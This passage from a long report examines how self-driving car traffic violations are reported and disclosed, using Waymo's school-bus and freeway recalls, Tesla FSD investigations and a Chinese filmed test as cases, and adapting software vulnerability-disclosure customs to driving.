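These are three of the most useful fields. An outsider can't tell whether a crash came before or after a repair without the version, and often can't tell whether the car broke a rule or another driver ran into it without the narrative. A company may have a good reason to conceal a technical detail in the narrative, such as the name of an unreleased sensor. The colour of the traffic light and the movements of the other cars are much harder to justify as trade secrets, since anyone at the junction could have seen them.

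Crash totals are also hard to compare, because companies do not have to report how far their cars drive. Suppose the spreadsheets show 100 crashes for one company and 20 for another. If the first company's cars drove 50 million miles and the second's drove 2 million, the first company's crash rate was a fifth of the second's (2 per million miles against 10).

The order also covers some events that are not violations and leaves out many that are. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, the company had to report it within five days because the car hit a pedestrian, whether or not it broke a rule. The Waymo car that drove round the school bus in Atlanta hit nobody, so the order did not require a report. Nor does it require one when a car runs a red light through an empty junction, speeds past a school or forces a cyclist to swerve without falling. NHTSA can still investigate such events,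 and it says in the order that it will consider information about incidents without a crash, but it has to learn about them from somebody else.

### California, Europe and China

California's reporting rules are older than NHTSA's order. A company testing automated cars there has traditionally had ten days to notify the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) of a collision that caused damage, injury or death. The reports are public and include the weather, lighting, road conditions and the vehicles' movements before the collision, along with a written account.

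Goedicke and colleagues also looked at California's annual reports on disengagements during tests and found many of the descriptions too vague to use. Waymo, for example, often wrote of an "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances". Even a careful disengagement report leaves out violations that neither the software nor the safety driver interrupted.

Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the maker of a driverless car that appears to have broken a traffic law. The maker must pass the notice to the DMV. Police can issue a notice without a crash, so notices cover violations that the federal order misses. But the police have to learn of the violation, and a notice doesn't show why the software made the mistake. If the DMV published the notices with the time, place and law involved, other makers would at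 least know which situations to test. Members of the public can also report incidents to the DMV through a web form.

In Europe, the law requires cars with higher levels of automation to carry an event data recorder, a device that saves some data around a crash. Sandhaus and colleagues found these recorders of little use for research because they do not capture details of the place, the time or the car's path, and the data become available only by court order. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also require makers to report safety problems that occur in service. Those reports go to the authorities, so a maker may fix a problem without other makers or the public learning what happened.

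China's national rules for road tests, issued in 2021, require companies to report the most serious accidents to the authorities within 24 hours. This deadline is shorter than the American one, but the duty again applies only after an accident, so a car that merely runs a red light would not trigger it.

Other countries differ in what they require companies to record and report. According to the 2024 survey by Goedicke and colleagues, Singapore required test cars to carry a recorder that stored data in an approved format. Sweden gave companies up to a year to report an incident and largely let them decide what to include. A report that arrives after a year may describe software the company replaced months earlier.

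### Could another maker reproduce a published crash?

Another company could usually reproduce the type of crash described in an NHTSA report, but not the exact crash. A full narrative may say that a robotaxi turned left on green and hit a cyclist who was crossing from the right, but the report lacks exact positions, timing, a scenario file and a sensor log. If the company that filed it has marked most of the narrative as confidential, an engineer elsewhere can't even reconstruct the general situation.

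The reports are more useful to NHTSA than to other makers. They are meant to show the agency which crashes deserve a closer look, and NHTSA can then demand the logs. The downloadable spreadsheet has a field for whether a company has data on a crash, but it doesn't include the data.

More detail in the narrative would help but would not be enough, because computers can't easily compare free text and companies describe similar events differently. Goedicke and colleagues propose a standard format and point to OpenSCENARIO, which describes traffic situations in a form that different simulators can read. A company could then submit a file that others could run, instead of a paragraph they would have to interpret, although the crash might not recur in every simulator.

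### Sharing the scenario without the model

A company could share what happened on the road and keep quiet about what happened inside its software. Goedicke and colleagues describe a proposal in which a third party rebuilds an accident as a virtual scenario, removes identifying details and puts it in a shared database. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a common simulation platform to which companies contribute dangerous situations. A scheme that combined the two could work like this:

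1. The company finds a violation in its logs and extracts the road layout, the signals, the weather and the movements of everyone involved.
2. It leaves out the camera images, the lidar data, and everything its software detected, predicted or planned.
3. The third party compares the scenario with the original log, to make sure that the company has not left out anything important. It then removes the company's name and adds the rule that the car broke.
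4. Other makers run the scenario on their own software and keep the results to themselves, unless a regulator asks for them.

The company must trust the third party, which has to see the log in step 3. Sandhaus and colleagues think universities could play this role, and several of their interviewees were more willing to share data with academics than with competitors. Universities have a conflict of interest if they depend on the same companies for money or data, so Sandhaus and colleagues advise universities to refuse any agreement that does not let them publish a usable dataset.

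Removing the company's name may not hide its identity. If only one company runs robotaxis in a city, a scenario with that city's street layout identifies it. The third party could move the scene to an invented junction with the same geometry, or wait until several companies have submitted similar cases. Waiting would protect the companies better, but other makers' cars would not be tested on the scenario until then. Goedicke and colleagues want data on collisions and disengagements to be available within one to two weeks.

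Shared scenarios would help little with perception faults. If a car missed a stop arm because of low sun, a simulator might not reproduce the glare, and other makers would need the actual images. Companies can share those without the rest of the log. The public CODA dataset already contains images of unusual objects and situations on real roads. Sandhaus and colleagues cite a study in which object detectors' recall, a measure of how many objects they find, fell to 12.8% on such cases.

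Federated learning lets companies improve a model together without sharing their cases. Each company starts with the same model and trains it on its own private data. It then sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator, which combines them into a new version for everyone. One interviewee's company was working on this, and he said similar methods had improved medical algorithms by 30 to 40%. But the companies would have to agree on a common model, and many regard their model's design as a secret. The method also produces no violation cases, so a regulator could not use it to check whether a particular fault was gone.

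For violations without a crash, a scenario database would still need a rule about what companies must submit, because they have little reason to volunteer their worst mistakes. California's DMV could start by requiring a scenario file for every police notice that the company does not successfully dispute. The police and the company would already know about the violation, so the file would reveal few secrets. Other makers could then test the same situation before one of their own cars encountered it.

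## What happened when violations on public roads were made public?

Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after a television station showed one doing it, and even after the company updated its software and filed a recall. The publicity led to a federal investigation and probably helped turn a quiet update into a formal recall. It is much less clear whether the publicity caused the repair, because Waymo had already changed the software when most of the footage came out. Official files give dates for almost every step, so this case offers an unusually good chance to separate the effects of private warnings, regulatory pressure, and publication.

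### From the Atlanta video to the first update

Waymo rolled out the faulty release widely in mid-September 2025. On 22 September, the day of the Atlanta violation, Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. The first of the 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault dates from three days later. By early October, Waymo therefore probably had its own record of the problem and a citation in the post, and viewers in Atlanta had seen a robotaxi drive round a bus.

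The published Atlanta report alone led NHTSA to open its investigation on 17 October, as the manufacturer had reported no incident. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency also reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened before. It was right, as cameras on Austin's school buses had filmed 14 such incidents by early November.

The effect on the software is harder to judge. Waymo says only that its engineers found the cause and wrote a change in October. If they found the cause before NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, the investigation did not prompt the repair, though the television video still might have. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the change as a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. The timing is equally consistent with Waymo reacting to its regulator or to its own worsening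 figures.

The hotfix may not have been Waymo's first attempt. In October, Waymo said it had already improved its systems, according to School Bus Fleet.

NHTSA's questionnaire of 3 December required Waymo to explain how it first learned of each incident. A table of those answers, with dates, would show how often a citation, a news report or a complaint alerted Waymo before its own monitoring did, while revealing almost nothing about how the software works.

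### Waymo's assurance and Austin's letter

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. It had started installing the hotfix that day and did not finish until 17 November. On 20 November, the district's lawyers replied with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the letter demanding that Waymo stop driving during school hours. Five of the 19 violations in the letter had happened after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

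The district's evidence did not quite support its conclusion that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The last of the 19 violations that FOX 7 Austin describes was on 14 November, three days before the last cars received the hotfix, so all five could have involved cars with the old software. The five violations do show that Waymo gave its assurance too early, since anyone at the district who read on 5 November that updates were in place would have assumed that the cars passing its buses had them.

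Waymo also disputed how dangerous the violations were, telling FOX 7 that its cars had "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". That may be true even of the case with the student, since a person can be in the road without being in the car's path. But Texas law requires a driver to stay stopped for the bus even if the way looks clear, and a child who has just crossed may turn back for a dropped bag.

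The district's letter was at first a private warning, but NHTSA knew of it within four days. In her email of 24 November, Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, also asked whether Waymo planned to file a recall for its fix. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the company announced it late on Friday, 5 December.

The district released its footage in early December, weeks too late to have prompted the hotfix. The release is also very unlikely to have started the discussion about a recall, because NHTSA had already raised the question, but the many television reports may have made it harder for Waymo to refuse one.

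An earlier recall suggests what happens under less public pressure. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars had at least seven slow crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes months after fixing problem* reports that Waymo had finished updating the cars by late December 2024 but filed the recall only in May 2025, more than four months later. Federal law requires a recall for a safety defect even if the maker has already repaired it. In the school bus case, Waymo filed 23 days after finishing the update. Two cases are weak evidence, and NHTSA was investigating in both, but the letter and the questions from NHTSA seem to have influenced the recall more than the repair.

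Although every car already had the new software, the recall mattered because it required Waymo to publish a dated account of the fault. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from that account.

The district most wanted Waymo to suspend service around schools. Waymo refused and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district could write letters, post tickets and release videos, but it had no power to take the cars off the road.

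### Was the district a fair judge?

The school district wants cars to stop for its buses. Its letter said it was considering legal action, so it had reason to present the facts as strongly as it could. Money was probably not a motive. At $300 each, the 24 tickets come to $7,200. By comparison, the district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, which would bring in about $2.1 million if everybody paid.

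The cameras were quite a fair test. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had put them on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Nobody arranged a difficult scene for the software, and it had to follow the same rule as every other driver in Austin. But the 19 videos that the district released showed only Waymo's violations, and not that human drivers illegally pass its buses dozens of times on an ordinary school day.

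In early December, the district also helped Waymo test its cars by lending it a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars for four hours, and the district's staff did whatever the company asked. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that two or three more violations followed the test.

### After the update

By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations. The first 19 had happened by 14 November, so the other five seem to have happened in the next two months. At least some of them came after the hotfix had reached every car. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that Austin officials had pointed to at least three such violations.

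The rate of violations fell. There were 19 in the twelve and a half weeks from the first day of school to 14 November, or about 1.5 a week, and five in the almost nine weeks that followed, or about 0.6 a week. School buses don't run over Thanksgiving and the winter holidays, so the rate per school week in the second period was probably close to one. That would be an improvement, but far short of the guarantee the district had asked for. Some of the fall could also be luck, since the second period had only five violations.

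At least one of the five violations had a different cause from the fault in the recall. The violation of 12 January followed a remote assistant's wrong answer, which no change to the priority-vehicle feature would have prevented. The NTSB's account also shows how much a single video can leave out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for that bus. Four human drivers then went past, the assistant gave the wrong answer, and the Waymo car went past too, followed by a fifth human driver. A federal agency investigated only one of the six vehicles that broke the law, the Waymo car.

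On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency says most of the incidents came after the repair, but it has not concluded that the repair failed, and this timing is compatible with a repair that worked fairly well.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA lists eight citations from Austin but treats both the number of incidents reported by Waymo and the total as confidential. Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the weekly rate fell. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, and 30 in the 27 weeks after that. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell by half, from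 2.2 to 1.1. Waymo's fleet was also growing, so the rate per car would have fallen further.

The public figures suggest that the total is larger than news reports indicate. If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, at least 20 more must have happened after the repair for those to be the majority. The press has reported about five later violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, at least one of which came before the repair. So either NHTSA left out many of Austin's 19, or it knows of incidents that nobody has published. Some of these incidents may not be violations, because NHTSA also asked Waymo about cars that passed a bus while it was only preparing to load.

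If Waymo's claim in The Straits Times that it has had no citations since March 2026 is right, its cars began to stop reliably for school buses about half a year after the Atlanta broadcast. The claim is encouraging but limited evidence, because school buses barely run in the summer, a citation requires a camera and someone to review the footage, and the first event on Waymo's own list, in September 2025, led to no citation. A better measure would be how many times Waymo's monitoring has detected a car passing a bus since March, which the company could publish.

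### Better than human drivers?

When Waymo announced the recall, it said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Its Safety Board had looked at how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall. Waymo may well be right, but neither the announcement nor the recall report includes the rates of illegal passing for its cars and for human drivers.

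The district's cameras recorded 24 violations. Calculating a violation rate also requires the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus in Austin, which nobody outside the company seems to have. In December, NHTSA asked for this number for each vehicle. The fleet's two million miles a week can't replace it, because a car can drive all night without meeting a school bus.

The Austin figures allow a rough comparison between Waymo and the average driver. If all drivers together illegally pass stopped school buses about 7,000 times a year, they did so about 3,500 times in the half of the school year that ended in mid-January. Waymo's 24 violations are 0.7% of that, so its cars passed less often than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Their share could be that high in the parts of Austin where Waymo picks up passengers, but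 that is a guess. The comparison also combines the months before and after the software update, while Waymo's claim concerns only the updated software.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Injury crashes are a more important measure of safety than passing buses, and the figure may be a good reason not to panic about the videos, but it doesn't resolve the district's complaint. A car that rarely injures pedestrians can still have a fault that sends it past a stop arm, and Waymo decided that this fault deserved a recall.

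Comparing Waymo with the average human driver also leaves out how much more widely Waymo can correct a violation. A ticket in Austin changes, at best, one driver's behaviour, while Waymo can repair thousands of cars in under two weeks. It is therefore reasonable to expect more of Waymo after its first few violations than of the next human driver who illegally passes a bus.

### Floods and freeways

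Waymo filed further recalls in 2026 for problems that it says it identified itself. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the first followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water and slowed down, but drove on. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a risk of flooding. It decided on a recall four days later.

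Waymo had taken 71 days after the first known school-bus event to reach the same decision. The flood recall therefore shows that Waymo can act very quickly without a campaign of letters and videos. But the flood case was easier, because the danger to a car in deep water is obvious, nobody needed to find a hidden cause first, and keeping cars off some roads in heavy rain costs a robotaxi company less than stopping service while children travel to and from school. The recall was also only a stopgap. When the Los Angeles Times published *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads*, Waymo was still working on the permanent repair, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing it.

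The freeway problem took longer to fix. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving, introduced operational measures to improve awareness of closures, and then lifted the restrictions. It did not file a recall. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. The software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or done both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

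The same day, a passenger named Elliot Slade posted a video and an account of his ride. SFist (2026) quotes him as writing that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". Slade had little to gain from posting it. He told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that Waymo had given him three free rides and that he wasn't sure he would use them. His fear was surely real, but a terrified passenger is a poor judge of speeds and distances, and he could not have known why the car sped up. His post was useful as a violation case mainly because it gave a time and a place.

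In Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction Zones*, a Waymo spokesperson said the company had identified the problem. That may be true, but people outside the company could also have helped. Seven cars had ended up among construction workers, at least one with police behind it, and that must have led to several phone calls. Slade's post and the committee's meeting have the same date, so we can't tell from the order of events whether his post made any difference. The recall followed on 8 June, three weeks after the Bay Area events. Waymo had responded to the six cars in Phoenix with operational changes and no recall, so something about the second batch persuaded it to go further. It may have been the publicity, or the discovery that its first measures had not been enough.

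The table sets these recalls beside the school-bus one and the two that Waymo filed in November 2026.

| Problem | Vehicles | First event listed | What Waymo changed | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | Software, 5–17 November 2025 | Decided 2 December 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Driving restrictions the same day; repair still to come in May | Decided 24 April 2026 |
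| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | Restrictions in April and May; software, 16–29 June | Decided 8 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | No freeway driving; repair still to come in November | Filed 19 November 2026 |
| Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | Software, mid-September to 6 November | Filed 19 November 2026 |

The number of vehicles in each recall reflects the size of Waymo's fleet, not the extent of the harm. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after an incident involving one car in a flood, because all of them ran the same software.

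### The repair that did not last

Waymo began returning its cars to the freeways on 25 June, with software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. By autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) cites the recall documents and counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

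Another robotaxi came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. Most drivers understand the signal and stay behind. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that the Waymo car tried to get past, and the officer had to hold it back.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driving there an imminent hazard because its cars kept entering active construction zones. Within days, Waymo went further than the order required and stopped driving on freeways nationwide. In Austin, Waymo had refused the school district's request to pause for about eight hours a day, even with 19 violations on film. The DMV, however, had the legal power to order a stop. Its reasons also suggest that it acted because the incidents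 were repeated, so the earlier ones, some of them public, may have contributed to the ban.

In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson describes the two November recalls as standard steps in refining the technology. That description is generous for the closed lanes, because the summer repair was meant to handle nearly the same situation. Like the school-bus update, the repair may have covered the known cases but not all similar ones. Waymo could object that a lane closed by cones and a police car weaving across the freeway are different problems for the software, and they probably are, but a regulator deciding whether the cars belong on the freeway has less reason to care about the difference.

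Of the cases here, the other November recall comes closest to a repair without publicity. On 8 May, an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Cross-traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. These details come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on AutoSpies, a car-enthusiast site that is not a strong source. But The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline, including that Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

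Waymo started installing that update about four months after the crash, but started installing the school-bus hotfix only about six weeks after the Atlanta violation. The faults were different, so this comparison is weak evidence that publicity speeds up repairs. The school-bus fault had come in with a recent release, so the engineers knew where to look, while remembering an officer the car can no longer see may require an entirely new ability. The hand-signal recall does show that Waymo will repair a fault without a public campaign, and that the public may then not hear about it until half a year after the crash.

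### Tesla's owners

Because Tesla sells its cars, the best witness to a violation is often the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver assistance system that follows a route through city traffic, stops at lights and makes turns while the driver watches. Owners have posted videos of it for years, including some of cars running red lights or turning into the wrong lane.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by about 2.9 million Teslas with this system. It started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on red. By December the agency had at least 80 violations on its list: 62 from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla's own reports and four from the media. So the press and the videos it picked up supplied only 5% of the cases. The dull official complaint form did most of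 the work, perhaps because it asks for the vehicle, the date and the place, which a short clip often lacks. (These complaints are public too.)

A system that starts to cross on red has a fault whether or not somebody stops it in time. Tesla can answer nearly every video with its general position that the driver remains responsible, but that position only addresses who is to blame.

When NHTSA opened the investigation, it noted that several Teslas had run the red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. A local change may have been the right remedy if the cause was the map or an unusual arrangement of signals. But if the software misreads that type of signal, the same problem will occur at other junctions, where fewer people have complained about it.

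Videos posted by Tesla owners can't be used to estimate how often the system fails, because the owners choose what to post. Some run channels that depend on viewers, and a near miss attracts more viewers than an hour of good driving. Others own Tesla shares or love the car, so they have reason to show it driving well. A clip can still be good evidence of a single violation if it shows the traffic light, the car's screen with the system switched on, and the driver's hands and feet. Without the screen and the feet, Tesla can fairly reply that the driver may have been pressing the accelerator.

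### A filmed test in China

In July 2025, the Chinese car site Dongchedi released a test of driver assistance systems, filmed with the state broadcaster CCTV. It put 36 car models through hazards such as a stationary vehicle at a night-time construction site. Six of the hazards were on a closed stretch of motorway and nine were in city settings. Many cars crashed. No model passed all six motorway tests, and the Tesla Model 3 and Model X did best on them, passing five each.

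The makers' replies depended largely on how well their cars had done. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, pointed out that Tesla's cars had come first even though restrictions on exporting data from China had left them without local training data. The alliance of car brands that use Huawei's technology declined to comment on what it called a "so-called test". Neither Musk nor the alliance announced any software changes in these replies.

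Dongchedi grew out of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and earns its money largely from carmakers' advertising and from referring potential buyers to dealers. Spectacular crashes bring it viewers but also annoy advertisers, and most of the cars that did badly came from Chinese brands. The site's interest in keeping advertisers happy makes it harder to believe that it invented its results to please its customers, but is little evidence of whether it wanted drama.

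Critics' more serious objection was that the test conditions varied from car to car. When a human driver cuts in front of the tested car, the gap will differ by a few metres from one run to the next, which at motorway speed can be the difference between a near miss and a crash. A car that failed one such run might pass the next, so a ranking based on a handful of scenes can put two similar systems several places apart. Repeating each scene several times would help, but that costs much more with real cars on a closed motorway than in a simulator.

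A crash in this test was also not necessarily a violation, and an attentive driver would have braked at many of the obstacles, so the results are limited evidence about safety on real roads. The test still had a purpose, because carmakers had been advertising their systems in terms that encouraged people to relax, and viewers could now see an expensive car drive straight into a construction site.

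An engineer could do less with the film. A maker could look up its own car's data only if it could get the car, and to recreate the scene it would also need the position and speed of the vehicle that cut in. With those measurements, a maker that thought its car had faced a harder scene than its rivals' cars had could have tried to prove it, and a maker whose car had really failed could have worked on fixing the failure.

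## Should the maker be told first, or everyone at once?

Whoever has evidence that a self-driving car broke a traffic rule without being provoked can usually publish it at once, because it is of little use to an attacker. With a vulnerability, the maker should normally hear first and the public after a deadline. People in computer security developed these customs for flaws that attackers exploit, and the customs need some changes to fit driving.

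### The customs of software security

Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes everything immediately, without waiting for the maker. Supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users can protect themselves only if they know about it, and that embarrassment makes companies work faster. The main objection is that publishing this way reveals the flaw to many attackers who could not have found it themselves, before anyone has a fix.

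With private reporting, the researcher tells only the maker, which then decides whether anyone else hears of the problem. This keeps the details from attackers and gives the engineers time to fix the flaw. It works well if the maker cares, but if the maker doesn't, the researcher has no way to pressure it.

Most security researchers now accept a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. People used to call this "responsible disclosure". *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) points out that this name favours one view of responsible behaviour.

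The deadlines vary. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that has passed on flaw reports since the late 1980s, has traditionally published after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 describes how companies should receive reports and publish advisories, but leaves the number of days to the companies.

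The car industry has its own coordinator, the non-profit Automotive Security Research Group (ASRG). Under ASRG's *Responsible Disclosure Policy & Process* (2025), a maker has five business days to acknowledge a report. If it stays silent, ASRG sends a reminder on day 30, looks for other contacts in the company on day 40 and starts preparing publication on day 50. The standard publication date is day 90, so a maker cannot keep a flaw secret by ignoring the emails.

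Some carmakers also take reports directly. Mercedes-Benz tries to reply within two business days and finish its internal analysis within five, though it guarantees neither. It warns that fixing a vehicle takes significantly longer than fixing an ordinary computer system because the software has to meet safety rules.

None of this helps much if the only way to report a fault is a public bug tracker. When Zhou and Sun reported vanishing obstacles on Apollo's tracker, Baidu and the public could read the report at the same time.

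### What is different about a car

Many driving faults happen without an attacker. Nobody learned from the television video from Atlanta how to make another Waymo car drive round a school bus, so the usual argument for secrecy, that publishing a flaw helps attackers exploit it, hardly applies.

The people at risk are also less able to protect themselves than computer users are. Someone who hears that a browser has a security hole can install the patch or use another browser. Only the maker can repair a robotaxi's software, and a child who crosses in front of a school bus never agreed to share the road with robotaxis.

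Before the maker repairs a fault, other people can prevent harm only if they know about it. A bus driver who knows that Waymo's robotaxis sometimes pass stopped school buses can keep the children on board until an approaching one has clearly stopped. A Tesla owner can switch off the self-driving software near roadworks, and a city can ask the company to pause its service. These warnings don't have to explain how the software works or include the time, place and recording that the maker needs.

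Repairs also reach robotaxis unusually fast. Attackers can use a patch for ordinary software to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Waymo owns its fleet and can update all of it in under two weeks, without waiting for customers to install anything. A maker can sometimes stop the harm even sooner by restricting where or when its cars drive, as Waymo did with flooded roads.

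### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose that a fault causes *r* harms a month in ordinary traffic. If someone publishes it, people who misuse it cause another *a* harms a month. The maker needs *T*1 months to fix a public fault and *T*2 months to fix one that only it knows about. The total harm is (*r* + *a*) × *T*1 with publication and *r* × *T*2 without it, so publication does less harm when

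(*r* + *a*) × *T*1 < *r* × *T*2

The table applies this to three faults, using invented numbers throughout. In each case the repair takes two months if the fault is public and five if it is private.

| Fault | *r* | *a* | Harms if public | Harms if private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car passes stopped school buses | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Car overlooks parked police cars at night | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
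| Car brakes hard, almost always because someone has tricked it | 0.2 | 3 | 6.4 | 1 |

The condition is easier to use in another form:

*a* < *r* × (*T*2 / *T*1 − 1)

With these repair times, the bracket is 5/2 − 1 = 1.5, so publication does less harm as long as misuse adds fewer than 1.5 harms for every harm that happens anyway. If publication does not speed up the repair, the bracket is zero, and publishing at best leaves the amount of harm unchanged.

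The same calculation can be applied to coordinated disclosure, for example with a three-month deadline for the police-car fault. If the maker meets the deadline, the fault causes 2 × 3 = 6 harms, fewer than the 8 under full disclosure. If the maker ignores the report until publication and then needs two months, the total is 6 + (2 + 2) × 2 = 14, which is worse than either alternative. The deadline therefore leads to fewer expected harms than full disclosure only if the maker has more than a 75% chance of meeting it, so a researcher who knows that a company never answers has good reason not to give it three months.

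The model leaves out a good deal:

- It ignores warnings. If publicity lets people avoid a quarter of the ordinary harms from the police-car fault, the public total falls from 8 to 7.
- It assumes that nobody misuses a private fault, although attackers can find faults by themselves.
- It counts every harm equally. A robotaxi that blocks a street for ten minutes is not as bad as one that hits a child.
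- It treats every repair as equally good. A team that works under public pressure may release a fix that causes new violations.
- It looks at one fault and one maker. Other makers may learn from a published case, and companies that expect publicity may test more carefully beforehand.

The biggest practical difficulty is that researchers rarely know *r* or *a*. Someone who found a violation in a simulator does not know whether it has ever happened on a road. The comparison is still useful because it shows what the disagreement is about. Two people who accept the same inequality can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks publicity halves the repair time and the other thinks it makes no difference.

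### Does publication speed up the repair?

The best evidence comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a security information site. They estimated that public disclosure of a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers were faster than makers of closed software.

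Suppose a company has a 10% chance each month of releasing a patch for a private flaw. The patch will take ten months on average. If disclosure raises the chance to 25%, the average falls to four months. The ratio of *T*2 to *T*1 is then 2.5, the same as in the invented examples. Converting monthly chances to average times this way works only if the chance stays constant. It probably doesn't, since most repairs become more likely as the engineers make progress.

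The study cannot establish for certain that publication led to the patches, because nobody chose at random which flaws to publish and when. If coordinators tend to publish when they hear that a patch is nearly ready, patches will follow publication closely even if publication has no effect. The researchers allowed for differences such as severity, but their data would not include a coordinator's private emails with a company.

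*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) also gives a theoretical reason to expect an effect. It models a company that chooses when to release a patch and a public body that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. Left alone, the company usually releases the patch later than would be best for society, because its customers bear much of the damage. A shorter period of secrecy makes it work faster. In the model, a longer period does not always lead to a better patch, which partly answers the worry about rushed repairs. If some users can protect themselves in the meantime, the public body should shorten the period further.

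Publicity also costs companies money. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that the maker's share price fell by about 0.6% on average across 147 announcements of flaws, and fell further if the company had no patch ready.

How disclosure affects misuse is less clear. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used data from honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks. On average, flaws that were both public and patched attracted more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. When a company patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks jumped and then declined, probably because attackers could learn from the patch what to look for.

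Publicity plausibly speeds up repairs to self-driving software too, but I would not assume the same factor of two and a half.

The companies in these studies sold software to customers who read security advisories and could switch to a competitor. Almost no passengers read bug reports before choosing a taxi, and Waymo is such a small part of Alphabet that bad news about its robotaxis hardly moves the share price. Robotaxi companies face more pressure from regulators, who can open an investigation or take the cars off the road.

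Repair times also differ. Mercedes-Benz's warning suggests that safety checks set a minimum repair time that publicity can't shorten. But Waymo's school-bus hotfix reached the whole fleet less than two months after the Atlanta violation, which is fast by ordinary software standards. The finding on attacks after a patch applies least, since every car in a robotaxi fleet gets the update. But it could matter for a company that built its vehicles on an old version of Apollo, because anyone can read the repair in the public code.

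### PlanFuzz: cars that are too cautious

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ways someone could stop a self-driving car without touching it or its software. Their tool, PlanFuzz, tests the planning module against common-sense rules, for example that an object entirely off the road should not keep the car from driving down an empty lane.

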